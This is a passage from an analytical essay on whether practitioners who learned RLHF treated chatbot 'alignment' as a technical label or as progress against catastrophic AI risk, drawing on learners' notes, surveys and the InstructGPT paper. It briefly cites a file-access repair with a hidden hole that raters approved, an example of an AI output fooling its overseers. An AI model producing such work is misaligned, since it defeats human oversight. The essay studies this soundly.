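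The course hadn't covered the oversight problem or catastrophe, so the note-takers had no such warnings to leave out. Ericsson's post is more informative because its source contained them. Ericsson asks "Whose values?" and rightly answers that they are those of the labelers and their instructors, which are far narrower than all human values. This was one of the main caveats in the InstructGPT paper. Ericsson leaves out two others, about obeying harmful instructions and about superhuman systems.

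Ericsson's post did convey how little compute the method needed compared with pretraining. Ericsson calculated that GPT-3's original training would have taken 32 years on a single high-end chip, and the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT only 192 days. The post ends by observing that alignment seems a more cost-effective way to make models helpful than further pretraining, and adds, "That's pretty cool!" Ouyang and colleagues had made the same argument, so the post accurately reported the part of the paper most useful to builders.

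Cikrikcioglu is the most explicit about what alignment means. He writes that a newly pretrained model lacks the "chat" capability, and in the next sentence restates this as "it is yet to align with human preferences". Later, explaining reinforcement learning in general, he remarks that "these models do anything for rewards". He meant this as a cheerful comment on how well trial and error works, though a safety researcher could have written it as a warning.

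These four examples are illustrations, not a representative sample. People who publish their notes are unusually diligent, and they write down what they need for a quiz or a project. Someone very worried about superintelligence might take the same notes on PPO, so the notes don't show whether the writer had that worry.

### Did practitioners merge the aims?

The evidence could fit three accounts of what practitioners believed. They may have treated making chatbots behave better and preventing catastrophe as the same aim, and so seen each better-behaved chatbot as progress against catastrophe. They may have used "alignment" as the name of a technique, without any view on catastrophe. Or they may have understood that the two aims were different and decided that the risk of catastrophe was small.

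Merging would matter most but has the least evidence. None of the four learners claims that RLHF makes powerful AI safe. Gates's interviewees often expected normal development to take care of the problem, but they expected this before the explanations of RLHF reached them. The best hint is the number of Field's respondents who said they knew about the alignment problem but not scalable oversight, though this has other explanations. The learners' silence proves little, because few people would think to write down such a belief in a tutorial. Researchers could settle much of this with a survey. They could show engineers the file-access repair with the hidden hole, explain that raters had approved it, and ask whether more RLHF would fix it, then ask what that answer implies for a system whose work nobody can check.

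There is much better evidence that practitioners used "alignment" as a technical label. The learners' notes and the code libraries use it that way. In language processing, it was already a technical term. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* introduces its chapter on the subject by recalling an older meaning, matching the words of a Chinese sentence to those of its English translation. At IBM, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) observed in *Scopes of Alignment* that much alignment research aims at generic helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They proposed widening this newer meaning by considering a model's competence, how long an alignment should last and how large an audience it should serve. Their wider version still concerns how well a model suits its users.

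Some people clearly knew the distinction and still rejected the risk. Field asked respondents for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives", and another that the pressing danger was unethical companies, not an evil AI. Neither treated a chatbot's politeness as evidence that the problem was solved. Schulman, who knew as much about RLHF as anyone, had given a similar reason for his own lack of alarm in 2023.

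Most researchers who read Russell's argument thought it pointed to an important problem, so "rejected" is too strong a word for researchers as a group. The median respondent also put the chance of extinction higher than most people would accept for a bridge collapsing or an aeroplane crashing. But researchers generally did not consider the problem more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Those at companies seem to have been somewhat more impatient with public alarm, but no less likely to have extinction as their main worry.

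The label is the most likely explanation of what ordinary engineers believed, though the evidence is thin. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, since an engineer can call a stage of training "alignment" at work and get her opinion about extinction from a newspaper. Christiano had hoped people would keep the two subjects apart, and many practitioners may have done so simply because nobody had told them they were connected.
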